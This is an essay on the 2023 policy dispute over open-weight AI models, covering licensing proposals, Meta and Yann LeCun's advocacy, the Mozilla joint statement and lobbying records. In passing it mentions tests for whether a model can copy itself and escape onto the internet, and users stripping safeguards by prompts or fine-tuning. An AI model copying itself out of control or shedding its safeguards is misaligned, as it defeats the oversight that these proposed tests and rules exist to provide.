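# Open-source advocates' appeals to governments against extinction-driven AI regulation in late 2023

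## Open models and the controls proposed in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, several companies and campaigners asked governments not to restrict AI models that their developers give away for download. Meta, which owns Facebook, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, made this case, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a coalition brought together by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Governments were then considering licences for the most capable models, which would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing one. Part of the push for licences came from researchers and company heads who had warned that AI might cause human extinction. The advocates of open models replied that such rules would give control of AI to the few companies that already led the market, mainly OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

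Whether a licence is compatible with a free download depends on exactly what the developer releases and what the licence would require after the download.

### Weights, services and downloads

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, often billions of them, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over many examples until the model produces the kind of output its developer wants. The model then uses the weights to calculate an answer to an input, such as a question. Code, training data and design also matter, but anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. The dispute in 2023 was over foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

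A developer can keep a model's weights on its own machines and let customers query the model through a web page or programming interface. This is a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. There are intermediate options, such as giving access only to vetted researchers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that later studied open models for the White House, lists several effects of making weights widely available. Users can customise the model with far less money and skill than they would need to train a new one, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data). They can also run it on their own hardware, so a hospital or bank need not send confidential records to an AI company. But the developer no longer sees how people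 use the model, and a hostile user can fine-tune the safeguards away and share the altered copy.

The safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users find prompts that get around them, and customers can sometimes weaken them by fine-tuning the model through the company's own interface. But the developer can respond by patching the model, closing an account or shutting the model down.

A developer cannot recall model weights once they are published. It can take the file down from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but everyone who has already downloaded it still has it and can share it by other routes. Mistral AI, a French start-up, published its Mixtral 8x7b model in December 2023 over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party able to withdraw a file. Even a limited release can become permanent. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023)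 describes how Meta announced its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave it only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of the terms of access.

The NTIA notes, however, that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to stop running them has some effect. Such a demand cannot be enforced against a small model on a private machine.

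### Llama 2 and the words "open source"

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a successor to its leaked model, this time for general download and commercial use. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, presented it as open source. Fortune (2023) quoted Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Hugging Face, who thought Llama 2 was not fully open source but was far more open than other releases.

The objection was to Llama 2's terms of use. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (a private contract with the user, not a government licence) lets anyone use, copy, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, with some exceptions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse at its discretion. Because the count applied only to that month, a start-up that grew to the same size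 later would not have needed permission. Nobody may use Llama 2 or its output to improve a competing language model. An attached policy prohibits many uses, including military work, weapons development, the operation of critical infrastructure, and disinformation. The licence covers weights and code and does not mention the training data.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejected the label within days. Its definition bars licences from discriminating against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, and its *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own models, largely agreed. It welcomed the most permissive Llama licence so far but called Meta's description of it misinformation, according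 to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*. The dispute went on for years, and a later Open Source Initiative post, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, accuses the company of "open washing".

Whether a model counts as "open source" matters less for government controls than the dispute over the label suggests. Many people on both sides in 2023 wrote "open source" when they meant open weights. Anderljung and colleagues explicitly use the term for any model that is freely available online, whatever its licence. A rule against publishing weights would have covered Llama 2, an open-weight model, whether or not it qualified as open source. Meta's licence did not restore meaningful control either. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. Meta can go to court over this but cannot delete the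 file itself.

### What the proposals would have required

The idea of a licence reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Developers would have to put their models through specific tests before deployment, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and let independent auditors check the results. Altman did not want these requirements to apply to the models that existed then. He said the easy way to set the threshold was by the computing power used in training, but he preferred to base it on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He said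 regulation should not disrupt open-source models and small companies below the threshold.

An open release below the licensing threshold would have been allowed. Above it, the developer of an open model could have taken the tests and hired the auditors like any other developer. Revoking a licence would force a company that runs a service to switch it off, but would have little effect on a company that had published its weights, because others would still have copies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, went further and wanted a monitoring agency with authority to "call things back", which is impossible once a model has been downloaded. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency and argued for rules on particular uses of AI. Such rules would not necessarily prohibit publishing weights.

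(Altman did not hold to this position. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, Fortune (2025) found his testimony "worlds away" from his earlier call for licensing.)

The warning that set the tone of the debate came on 30 May, two weeks after the hearing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carried a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, signed it, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* pointed out that executives of Microsoft and Google had signed too, "but notably not Meta". The statement proposed no rules and did not mention open models, but it mattered for them indirectly, because if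 AI could cause extinction, releasing a model that no one can recall looks like a much graver risk than releasing a faulty product.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, proposed controls in detail. Its 24 listed authors came from universities and think tanks, and also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as critics of licensing noticed. Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and some way of enforcing both. The strongest enforcement option they considered was requiring a licence to deploy a model, and perhaps another to develop it, but they thought licences would be excessive for existing systems. They also called the open release of models a potentially important public good, and they judged a model dangerous only if it added significantly to what people could already do without it.

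Their scheme centres on a risk assessment that determines how the developer may deploy the model. They give the following steps as an example. The last column adds what each step would mean for open weights, which the paper mostly does not spell out.

| Result of the assessment | What the developer would do | Could it publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk extremely unlikely, even if users later enhance the model | Nothing beyond other AI law | Yes |
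| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch closely for a period, for example 12 months | Not at first, perhaps afterwards |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Check who the customers are, restrict fine-tuning, forbid some applications, monitor use | No |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | Not deploy the model, and consider deleting it | No, and no closed service either |

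Open and closed models differ in the two middle rows. In the third row, a company with a closed model could stay in business by checking its customers and monitoring what they do, but a company with an open model could do neither. Anderljung and colleagues also advise developers to keep the ability to withdraw a deployed model at short notice, "for example by not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe". They compare this to security researchers keeping quiet about a flaw until the manufacturer has had time to fix it.

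In one of their footnotes, they quote a blunter version from Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US government. He openly called for a licensing regime under which models above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world", which would ban open weights above that threshold.

The proposal closest to becoming law came from US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman. They announced a framework for legislation on 8 September 2023, and Blumenthal hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Under the framework text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)",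 or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit them, and people harmed by a model could sue.

The framework does not mention open release or the recall of models. A developer of open weights could have registered, tested and documented its model before publication, and reported any incidents it heard about. The provisions on export controls and liability look harder to satisfy. The senators wanted export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries, but a file on the open internet is as easy to download there as anywhere else. Unless the statute had exempted published weights, this provision alone could have ruled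 out open release. A developer might also have been liable for harm done with copies that it could neither see nor stop. How either provision would have worked is a guess, because the framework was not turned into statutory language in 2023. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a narrower bill that the same senators introduced two years later. It would create a compulsory evaluation programme for models above a threshold of training computation, with a fine of $1 million for each day that a developer deploys one without taking part.

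### When a licence works as a ban

Suppose a company trains a powerful model, passes every test the regulator sets, and publishes the weights. Three months later, someone discovers that a few days of fine-tuning turn it into a useful assistant for making a weapon. If the model were closed, the company could block the method and, if necessary, withdraw the model. With the weights public, it can issue a warning and publish a safer version, but the old one keeps circulating. Now suppose the licence had required the company to be able to monitor users or withdraw the model. The regulator would have had to refuse the application at the outset, as it would for every open-weight developer, because none could meet that condition, however good its test results. Such a rule bans open weights for all models within its scope, even if it never mentions them.

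None of this applies to duties that a developer can carry out before publication. Registration, testing, audits and documentation cost money, which is a separate complaint, but they are possible for open and closed models alike. A legislator could even place every duty before release and require tests that assume hostile users will remove the safeguards and improve the model. The first row of the table comes close to this. The disagreement is then about how far a test done before release can be trusted to anticipate what thousands of users will get out of a model afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues had little confidence in this because models had repeatedly shown abilities that their developers had not foreseen. Their case for caution and the advocates' fear of a hidden ban rest on the same fact about downloads.

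Where the threshold is set also matters a great deal. The figure under discussion was 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) in training, which Anderljung and colleagues suggested might exceed the computation used for any model then in existence. A licensing requirement at that level would not have covered Llama 2, but would have applied to some later generation of models. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the week of the Bletchley summit, records critics' objection that the number was arbitrary and would hold back the next generation of models for no demonstrated reason. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework gave no number and offered only GPT-4 as an example, which would have set the threshold at a model already on the market.

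### July to November 2023

President Biden signed his Executive Order on AI on a Monday, and the two best-known appeals from open-source advocates appeared later that week. This timing limits how far the advocates' pressure can explain why the White House ordered a study of open models instead of a restriction, as people often say it does.

- **July:** Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation*.
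- **18 July:** Meta releases Llama 2.
- **8 September:** Blumenthal and Hawley announce their licensing framework.
- **30 October:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which includes the order for a study of open-weight models.
- **31 October:** The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness appears through Mozilla.
- **1–2 November:** Governments and AI companies meet at Bletchley Park in England for the AI Safety Summit.
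- **About 3 November:** Andreessen Horowitz and others publish a letter to Biden that objects to parts of the order.

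## Meta's and Yann LeCun's case to governments

Meta began its public campaign for open models in July 2023, more than three months before Biden signed the Executive Order. The campaign's most prominent advocate was Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio had signed the extinction statement in May, but LeCun thought such fears were preposterous. He made his case mildly to the US Senate in September, then attacked the heads of Meta's competitors by name in late October.

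### The Llama 2 statement

Alongside Llama 2, Meta published a statement of support with 99 signatures. In the three-sentence text on Meta's website, the signatories endorse "an open innovation approach to AI" because it brings scrutiny and trust, and they expect everyone to benefit from the opening of "today's Llama models". The text does not mention any government, law or licence.

Seven signatories worked for or advised Andreessen Horowitz, including its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, so the firm was on Meta's side months before it wrote to Biden. Managers from Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm, which sell chips to anyone who runs a model, also signed, as did professors from Berkeley, Kinshasa, Pretoria and São Paulo. The only government minister to sign was Omar Sultan Al Olama, who was responsible for AI in the United Arab Emirates, which had released its own open model. Alexandr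 Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, signed too.

The list is poor evidence of what experts in general thought, since Meta published only the names of people who agreed. The word "today's" also limited the endorsement, so signers were not promising to support the release of whatever Meta might build later.

### LeCun before the Senate Intelligence Committee

LeCun testified on 19 September, eleven days after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their licensing framework. Senators had already heard from the other side of the debate on 25 July, when Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appeared before a Senate subcommittee, according to Tech Policy Press.

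*Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) was milder than LeCun's social media posts and did not mention extinction or licensing. LeCun named safety and access as the two issues that would define AI's future and argued that open sharing would help with both. Outside researchers could find flaws in an open model, he said, and businesses could build on a model they could not afford to train. He also argued that a shared open model would become an industry standard, like the software of the early internet. He conceded that not every model "can or should be open sourced". He praised the White House's voluntary commitments, which Meta had joined, and offered to work with regulators on transparency and on standards for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults).

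LeCun added an argument about national security for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. If American companies shared their current tools, he claimed, the United States would improve its models faster than its adversaries could use them. The committee's official transcript, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that senators doubted this. Mark Warner, the chairman, had opened the hearing by observing that published weights help foreign governments as much as start-ups and hobbyists. When James Lankford asked about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, LeCun confirmed that it offered Llama 2 on its cloud service, though outside China.

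Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI and testified beside LeCun, partly accepted the internet comparison. He thought openness had been a good way to spread basic protocols but was less convinced that it suited specific powerful models. OpenAI kept its model behind an interface, which let it set rules for users and shut out Chinese developers. Ding's objection is a good one because a trained model can do work for a hostile state, while an internet protocol is a convention for passing data and gives that state little.

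Martin Heinrich asked whether any developer's safety team could judge if a release was wise. LeCun said the precautions for Llama 2 included filtered training data, thousands of hours of red-teaming by a separate group, a trial with friendly hackers at the DefCon conference and rewards for people who reported flaws. He said Meta had vetted the people who could download the first LLaMA, but he didn't mention that the model had leaked. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta about the leak in June, complaining that it had put a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors.

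LeCun did not state his policy position plainly until Jon Ossoff said he was not sure what LeCun was proposing and asked whether he wanted open source to be compulsory or just thought it preferable. LeCun replied that it should certainly not be mandatory, but that it should not be "regulated out of existence" either. He said some people thought future AI too dangerous to be accessible, but he and Meta believed the way to make the technology safe was to open it, "at least the basic technology", though not the products built on top.

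### October: an interview, a quarrel and a moral panic

LeCun was much blunter in a Financial Times interview shortly before the Bletchley summit, summarised in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He warned that regulating AI research would lead to "regulatory capture", the bending of rules to suit the companies they cover. He blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among leading companies, and called their belief that only they could be trusted with AI "incredibly arrogant".

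On Sunday 29 October, the day before Biden signed the order, LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting to capture the regulation of the industry, according to a copy of his post in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*. (The Decoder's report, *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, names Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI instead of Amodei, apparently by mistake, since CNBC also names Amodei.) He complained that the fears of Hinton, Bengio and Russell gave ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research, but he did not accuse them of seeking profit. He also claimed that the vast majority of academics were on his side, but offered no survey or other count. Within days he had signed both the Mozilla statement and the Andreessen Horowitz letter.

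Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, spoke at a London event before going on to Bletchley. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reports that Clegg compared the alarm over AI to earlier "moral panics" about video games, radio and the bicycle. He described a "Dutch auction" in which people tried to outdo one another with outlandish predictions. He recalled that ten years earlier experts had expected self-driving vehicles to put every truck driver out of work, but that America now had too few drivers.

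The truck drivers are a fair example of a forecast that came too early, but they are little help in deciding about open weights. A government can regulate self-driving trucks late, but it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Clegg also told the BBC in July 2023 that language models were "quite stupid", a claim about the models of that time and not their successors.

### What Meta's lobbying filings show

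The US Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies to report their spending on paid contacts with federal officials, but it does not count testimony to Congress or statements to the general public, such as interviews and posts, as lobbying contacts. Meta also spent $5.1 million on reportable federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, the most of any technology company, according to Axios (2023).

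Meta spent about $4.7 million on federal lobbying in the fourth quarter of 2023. This estimate is based on The Verge's *Meta had its biggest lobbying quarter ever* (2024), which reports that the $7.6 million Meta spent in the first quarter of 2024 was 64 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Adding the figure for the first nine months of 2023 from Issue One (2024), a campaign group, gives roughly $19 million for the whole year. Meta (2024) told investors that its 2023 revenue was $134.9 billion, so it spent about one dollar in every 7,000 on federal lobbying.

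Meta's lobbying spending therefore fell slightly in the quarter of the Executive Order and the Bletchley summit. The totals show no sign of a special effort in Washington that autumn. The large increase came afterwards, and Meta attributed most of it to the pay of its lobbying staff.

The lobbying entries contain little detail on AI. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Meta Platforms, Inc* covers one outside firm's work for the company and lists fourteen bills and resolutions, mostly about children's safety, competition and journalism. Two concern AI: a resolution urging Congress to pay attention to the subject and the AI Labeling Act of 2023. Neither title suggests licensing or open weights. Another firm, Jeffries Strategies, earned $45,000 from Meta in the third quarter. Its entry in ProPublica's database includes "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence" in a long list that runs from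 copyright to human trafficking. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework had no bill number to report, so its absence from such lists does not show whether Meta lobbied on it.

Nobody can work out from these documents how much Meta spent on defending open models:

- Companies do not have to divide their spending by issue, and a topic on the list does not reveal what the lobbyist asked for.
- Firms round their fees to the nearest $10,000 and need not disclose very small ones, as ProPublica explains.
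- Trade associations file separately. Issue One names Meta as a member of NetChoice and TechNet, and OpenAI belongs to TechNet too.
- Lobbying of state governments goes into state records. In September 2023, for example, Meta lobbied four Washington State legislators about AI, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission.

In early 2023 Meta had no outside lobbyists working on AI, according to Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army* (2024). A year later it had 15, along with 15 of its own staff, and was paying the outside lobbyists' firms $315,000 a quarter. Meta therefore built up a lobbying force during the year of the debate, even if these people also worked on other subjects.

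The filings count against LeCun's accusation that his rivals were engaged in "massive corporate lobbying", because his own employer was by far the bigger lobbyist. In the quarter before he made the accusation, Google reported $3 million and Anthropic, which had registered for the first time that year, at least $50,000. OpenAI spent $340,000 in the first quarter of 2024, less than a twentieth of Meta's total. LeCun may have meant lobbying in a wider sense that included his own efforts to influence governments. He had a point there, since Altman had suggested licences to the Senate in person and Google DeepMind was advising the British government before its summit.

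### The argument and the replies

LeCun made his case piecemeal in 2023, across the hearing, the interview and the posts. It starts with the claim that existing AI is nowhere near dangerous autonomy. He told the senators that a child quickly learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, but no robot can. Language models' fluency makes them seem cleverer than they are, but he said they could not plan or reason. He also denied that a more intelligent machine would want to dominate people, and attributed that idea to science fiction.

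In the Financial Times interview, LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would surpass humans in most areas. At the hearing, he guessed that human-level AI was a decade or two away, but warned that the number might be wrong. By then, he expected AI systems to have different designs and to plan their answers to satisfy built-in guardrails. His disagreement with Hinton and Bengio was therefore about how soon such machines would come and how hard they would be to control.

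This makes his opening claim a weaker argument against licensing than it looks, because the proposals mostly concerned future models. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a Senate forum that December, begins with the speed of progress and recalls that the best model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. If he is right to focus on the speed of progress, a list of what models could not do in September 2023 will soon be out of date. Misuse is a separate problem, because a model can help someone write malicious software without having any ambitions of its own.

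LeCun wanted governments to regulate AI products but not research and development. When Warner asked whether companies alone should test their models, LeCun said that this was what regulations were for, and mentioned driving assistance and medical image analysis, which are both finished products with a definite purpose. He regarded a foundation model as infrastructure, of little use until someone adapts it. Under this approach, a company that sells a diagnostic tool would answer to the medical regulator, but Meta would not need permission to train or publish the underlying model.

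The publication of a trained model is difficult to classify as either research or a product. Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use, which is hard to describe as research. But product rules cover only people who sell products, so they would not apply to someone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them to run a fraud. LeCun answered at the hearing that open language models had existed for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far". This was reasonable evidence about the models of those years, but it could not settle whether much stronger models would cause harm.

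Finally, LeCun argued that the real catastrophe would be control of AI by a few companies. He expected people to get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, whose owners would then shape what people know. He wrote that if governments regulated open models out of existence, a handful of companies from the American West Coast and China would own all the assistants, with grave consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. He told Ossoff that such a system "cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous".

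This is the most serious part of his case, and it does not depend on the motives of Altman or anyone else. But it is less certain than he made it sound. He wrote that concentration would follow "inevitably" if the warnings succeeded, but a licence required only above a high threshold would have left smaller open models alone. He could answer, as he more or less did in 2026, that people will simply use the best system available, so second-rate open models would not help much. That seems plausible, but it shows only that restrictions have a downside. To conclude that concentration is the more likely disaster, he needed some estimate of the other risks, and he mostly dismissed them.

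Hassabis replied on Tuesday 31 October in a CNBC interview, which NBC Chicago carried as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*. He disagreed with most of what LeCun had said and denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture. He described three groups of risk: present harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term problem of controlling very capable systems. He wanted governments to start early, rather than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". Open weights bear on the second group, which Hassabis called a question of "proliferation" and access, and LeCun's scorn for the Terminator does not address it. But Hassabis did not explain why the rules he had in mind would not favour Google, so he left LeCun's main worry unanswered.

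Hinton's best-known reply was to Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, rather than to LeCun. Ng had suggested that large companies would find it convenient not to compete with open models. Hinton took this as a claim that extinction was a big-tech conspiracy, and pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the fear was invented for profit, but it doesn't address LeCun's view that Hinton was sincere, mistaken, and useful to companies with other aims. Whether Hinton's belief would have helped those companies shut out competitors depends on the rules that governments would have written.

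### Meta's interest in open models

Meta had a commercial reason to oppose rules, just as Hassabis may have had one to want them. The Decoder compared its strategy to Google's with Android, the phone software that Google gives away. If developers everywhere build on Llama, Meta can sell services around it and benefit from tools written for its standard. LeCun told the senators that outsiders were sending Meta feedback on Llama 2 "absolutely all the time". Meta makes its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving the model away, whereas OpenAI had to charge for access to GPT-4. The Llama 2 licence also made an exception for the very largest companies, which suggests that openness was not Meta's only aim.

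None of this shows that LeCun was just saying what his employer wanted. In The Decoder's view, he could have worked anywhere and may have started Meta's open strategy himself. He has kept making the same case since leaving the company, which supports the idea that he believed it.

Meta's record is more mixed. In April 2026 it replaced the Llama line with Muse Spark, a closed model. Axios noted in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) that this was Meta's first model under Wang, who had been one of the 99 signatories of the statement for openness three years earlier. In August 2026 Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models at the time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026).

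Read literally, the 2023 case allows for a closed model like Muse Spark. The signatories had spoken of "today's" models, and LeCun had told the Senate that there was a role for both open and closed ones. But he had also told Ossoff that Meta's policy was to make the basic technology safe by opening it, which is hard to reconcile with Muse Spark. Meta has behaved much as a company would if it opened models when doing so was profitable. LeCun's warning about concentrated power might still be right, but the record undermines any plan to rely on Meta as the remedy, because a government that had exempted open weights in 2023 would have had no assurance that Meta would keep publishing them.

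### LeCun after 2023

LeCun repeated the charge of regulatory capture in November 2025, this time against Anthropic. The company had reported a cyberattack that AI carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy had responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun accused Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had already made a similar accusation. Murphy needed to know whether the attack happened as Anthropic described it, and an accusation about the company's motive is not evidence on that question.

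At the time, LeCun was reportedly preparing to leave Meta. He has since left and has a new company working on AI that can deal with the physical world, as he mentioned in a 2026 speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). He called the dangers of open AI "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to restricting the printing press in the 15th century, which he thought akin to "medieval obscurantism".

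LeCun's argument had partly changed with his audience. In 2023 he had told American senators that openness would keep the United States ahead and spread models that "represent and share our values". At the UN he recommended openness to countries that did not want to depend on American or Chinese companies. He was promoting Project Tapestry, in which institutions around the world would train a common model together. Each would keep its own data and share only the parameters its computers had learned from that data. LeCun said he had tried to interest Meta's leadership in playing an important part in the project, "but that didn't quite fly".

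LeCun had also revised his view of what language models can do. He said they still mostly stored and regurgitated knowledge, but he now made an exception for mathematics and computer code, where they could "invent new things a little bit". He considered the exception narrow because a computer can check a proof or a program automatically. It is an awkward exception in the dispute over open weights, since writing code is the skill that matters in a cyberattack.

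## The Mozilla statement and the Andreessen Horowitz letter

Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about regulation, although LeCun signed both the statement and the letter, and people often cite the two together as the open-source reply to the extinction warnings. Mozilla wanted binding rules for AI and welcomed much of Biden's executive order. Andreessen Horowitz complained to Biden about the order, and one of its partners told the Senate a month later that open source made "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

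### What the joint statement commits its signatories to

Mozilla's one-page *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* calls for making "openness, transparency, and broad access" in AI "a global priority". That phrase is probably a deliberate echo of the extinction statement from May, which used it for preventing human extinction and ranked extinction with other "societal-scale" risks. The joint statement also refers to "society-scale harm", but it does not mention extinction.

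The signatories concede that open models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. They add that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that experience shows that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, but they offer no examples. They also do not mention that nobody can recall open weights, the property that most worried supporters of licensing.

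The signatories of Mozilla's joint statement reject the view that society can be protected from large-scale harm only if companies keep their foundation models closed and under strict control, which they call naive at best and dangerous at worst. Few of their opponents believed this. Even Anderljung and colleagues would have allowed the open release of low-risk models. Someone who wanted licences only for models above a high threshold could have signed the statement without changing their mind.

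On regulation, the signatories warn that rushing into "the wrong kind" can concentrate power and hurt competition and innovation, but they do not explain which kind is wrong. They name no law, agency or country, and they do not mention licences, compute thresholds or the order that Biden had signed the day before. They ask for investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, with three aims:

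- **Independent research:** people outside the large companies should be able to study what AI can do and what harm it might cause, and share what they find.
- **Public scrutiny:** regulators should get help in adopting tools to monitor large AI systems.
- **Lower barriers to entry:** new developers who want to build AI responsibly should find it easier to start.

These aims depend on open weights to very different degrees. A start-up that cannot afford to train a model needs weights it can download and build on. A researcher can learn a good deal from supervised access to a closed model, though less than from the weights. Helping regulators monitor large systems would fit well into a licensing proposal.

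The signatories admit that they held "different, and sometimes divergent, perspectives", including on how developers should manage and release open-source AI. The statement is therefore weak evidence that they opposed any specific rule. A signature shows that someone wanted governments to take the benefits of openness seriously, but not whether that person would have accepted compulsory testing before release, a waiting period, or a ban on publishing the weights of the very largest models.

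### An unlikely coalition

Mozilla hosted the statement. The list of names, which is not alphabetical, begins with Camille François of Columbia University and Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation. Eight of the 82 people Mozilla lists worked for a Mozilla organisation or held a Mozilla fellowship.

The statement started with about 70 signatories, according to press accounts at the time. On 7 November, in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Surman and a co-author reported that more than 1,500 people had joined them in signing it. A later copy gives a total of 1,821, so more than four-fifths of the signatures came in the first week. Like Meta's list for Llama 2, the statement records only people who agreed, but its signatories come from a much wider range of organisations.

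Developers of open models, who had an obvious interest in the freedom to publish weights, were among the signatories. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, signed with LeCun, as did three people from Mistral, two from Hugging Face and two from EleutherAI. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz also signed, which connected the firm to this campaign too.

Some of the best-known critics of large technology companies also signed. They included Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the concentration of power in the industry, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, known for showing that commercial facial analysis systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, had spent years accusing Facebook of spreading disinformation, but she signed alongside two Meta executives. People from civil liberties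 groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now signed too.

These people had little reason to help Meta, so their support is more informative than that of Mistral or Hugging Face. They had long wanted outsiders to be able to inspect powerful systems, and a rule that kept all the best models inside a few companies would have made this harder. But this is an argument for access and accountability, and it does not imply that they trusted Meta to decide what to release.

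Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative and LeCun both signed the statement in October, although Maffulli's organisation had accused Meta in July of misusing the words "open source" for Llama 2. Both could sign because the statement set that dispute aside. It acknowledges a debate about what "open" means in AI but says the debate should not slow anyone down.

Two serving ministers signed: Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister for digital affairs, and Audrey Tang, who held the equivalent post in Taiwan. France had a young national champion in Mistral, and one of the company's three signatories, Cédric O, was a former French minister for digital affairs. Ministers rarely sign public appeals aimed partly at governments. Their signatures show that the case for openness already had supporters in government, but the statement was too vague to commit France or Taiwan to any policy.

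None of the 82 named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic as their employer.

### Mozilla's own position on regulation

*A Third Way on AI*, by Surman and his co-author, was more specific than the joint statement. They presented their position as an alternative to both "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear", and proposed using well-designed regulation, open markets and open source. They wrote that any framework should protect people from harm and hold companies accountable when they cause it. They praised the Executive Order for dealing with present harms while also exploring longer-term, "more speculative" ones, and for its request that the Federal Trade Commission promote competition. They regretted that the United States still had no comprehensive privacy law.

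They liked the discussions at Bletchley less. There they saw too much reliance on companies to regulate themselves, and some sympathy for licensing large language models. Against licensing they cited Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who thought it would increase concentration and might make AI more dangerous. (Narayanan had signed the joint statement.)

Mozilla also warned that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that "would shut down open-source AI". Its statement links the word "approaches" to a news report on Altman's Senate testimony in May. The implied criticism is unfair to Altman, who had wanted to exempt open-source models below his licensing threshold.

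The order told the Department of Commerce to collect views on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. Surman and his co-author welcomed this as a way to work out the "nuanced, well-informed approaches" they thought necessary. The organisers of the best-known appeal for openness had thus publicly endorsed the study within about a week of the order, though they did not claim to have caused it.

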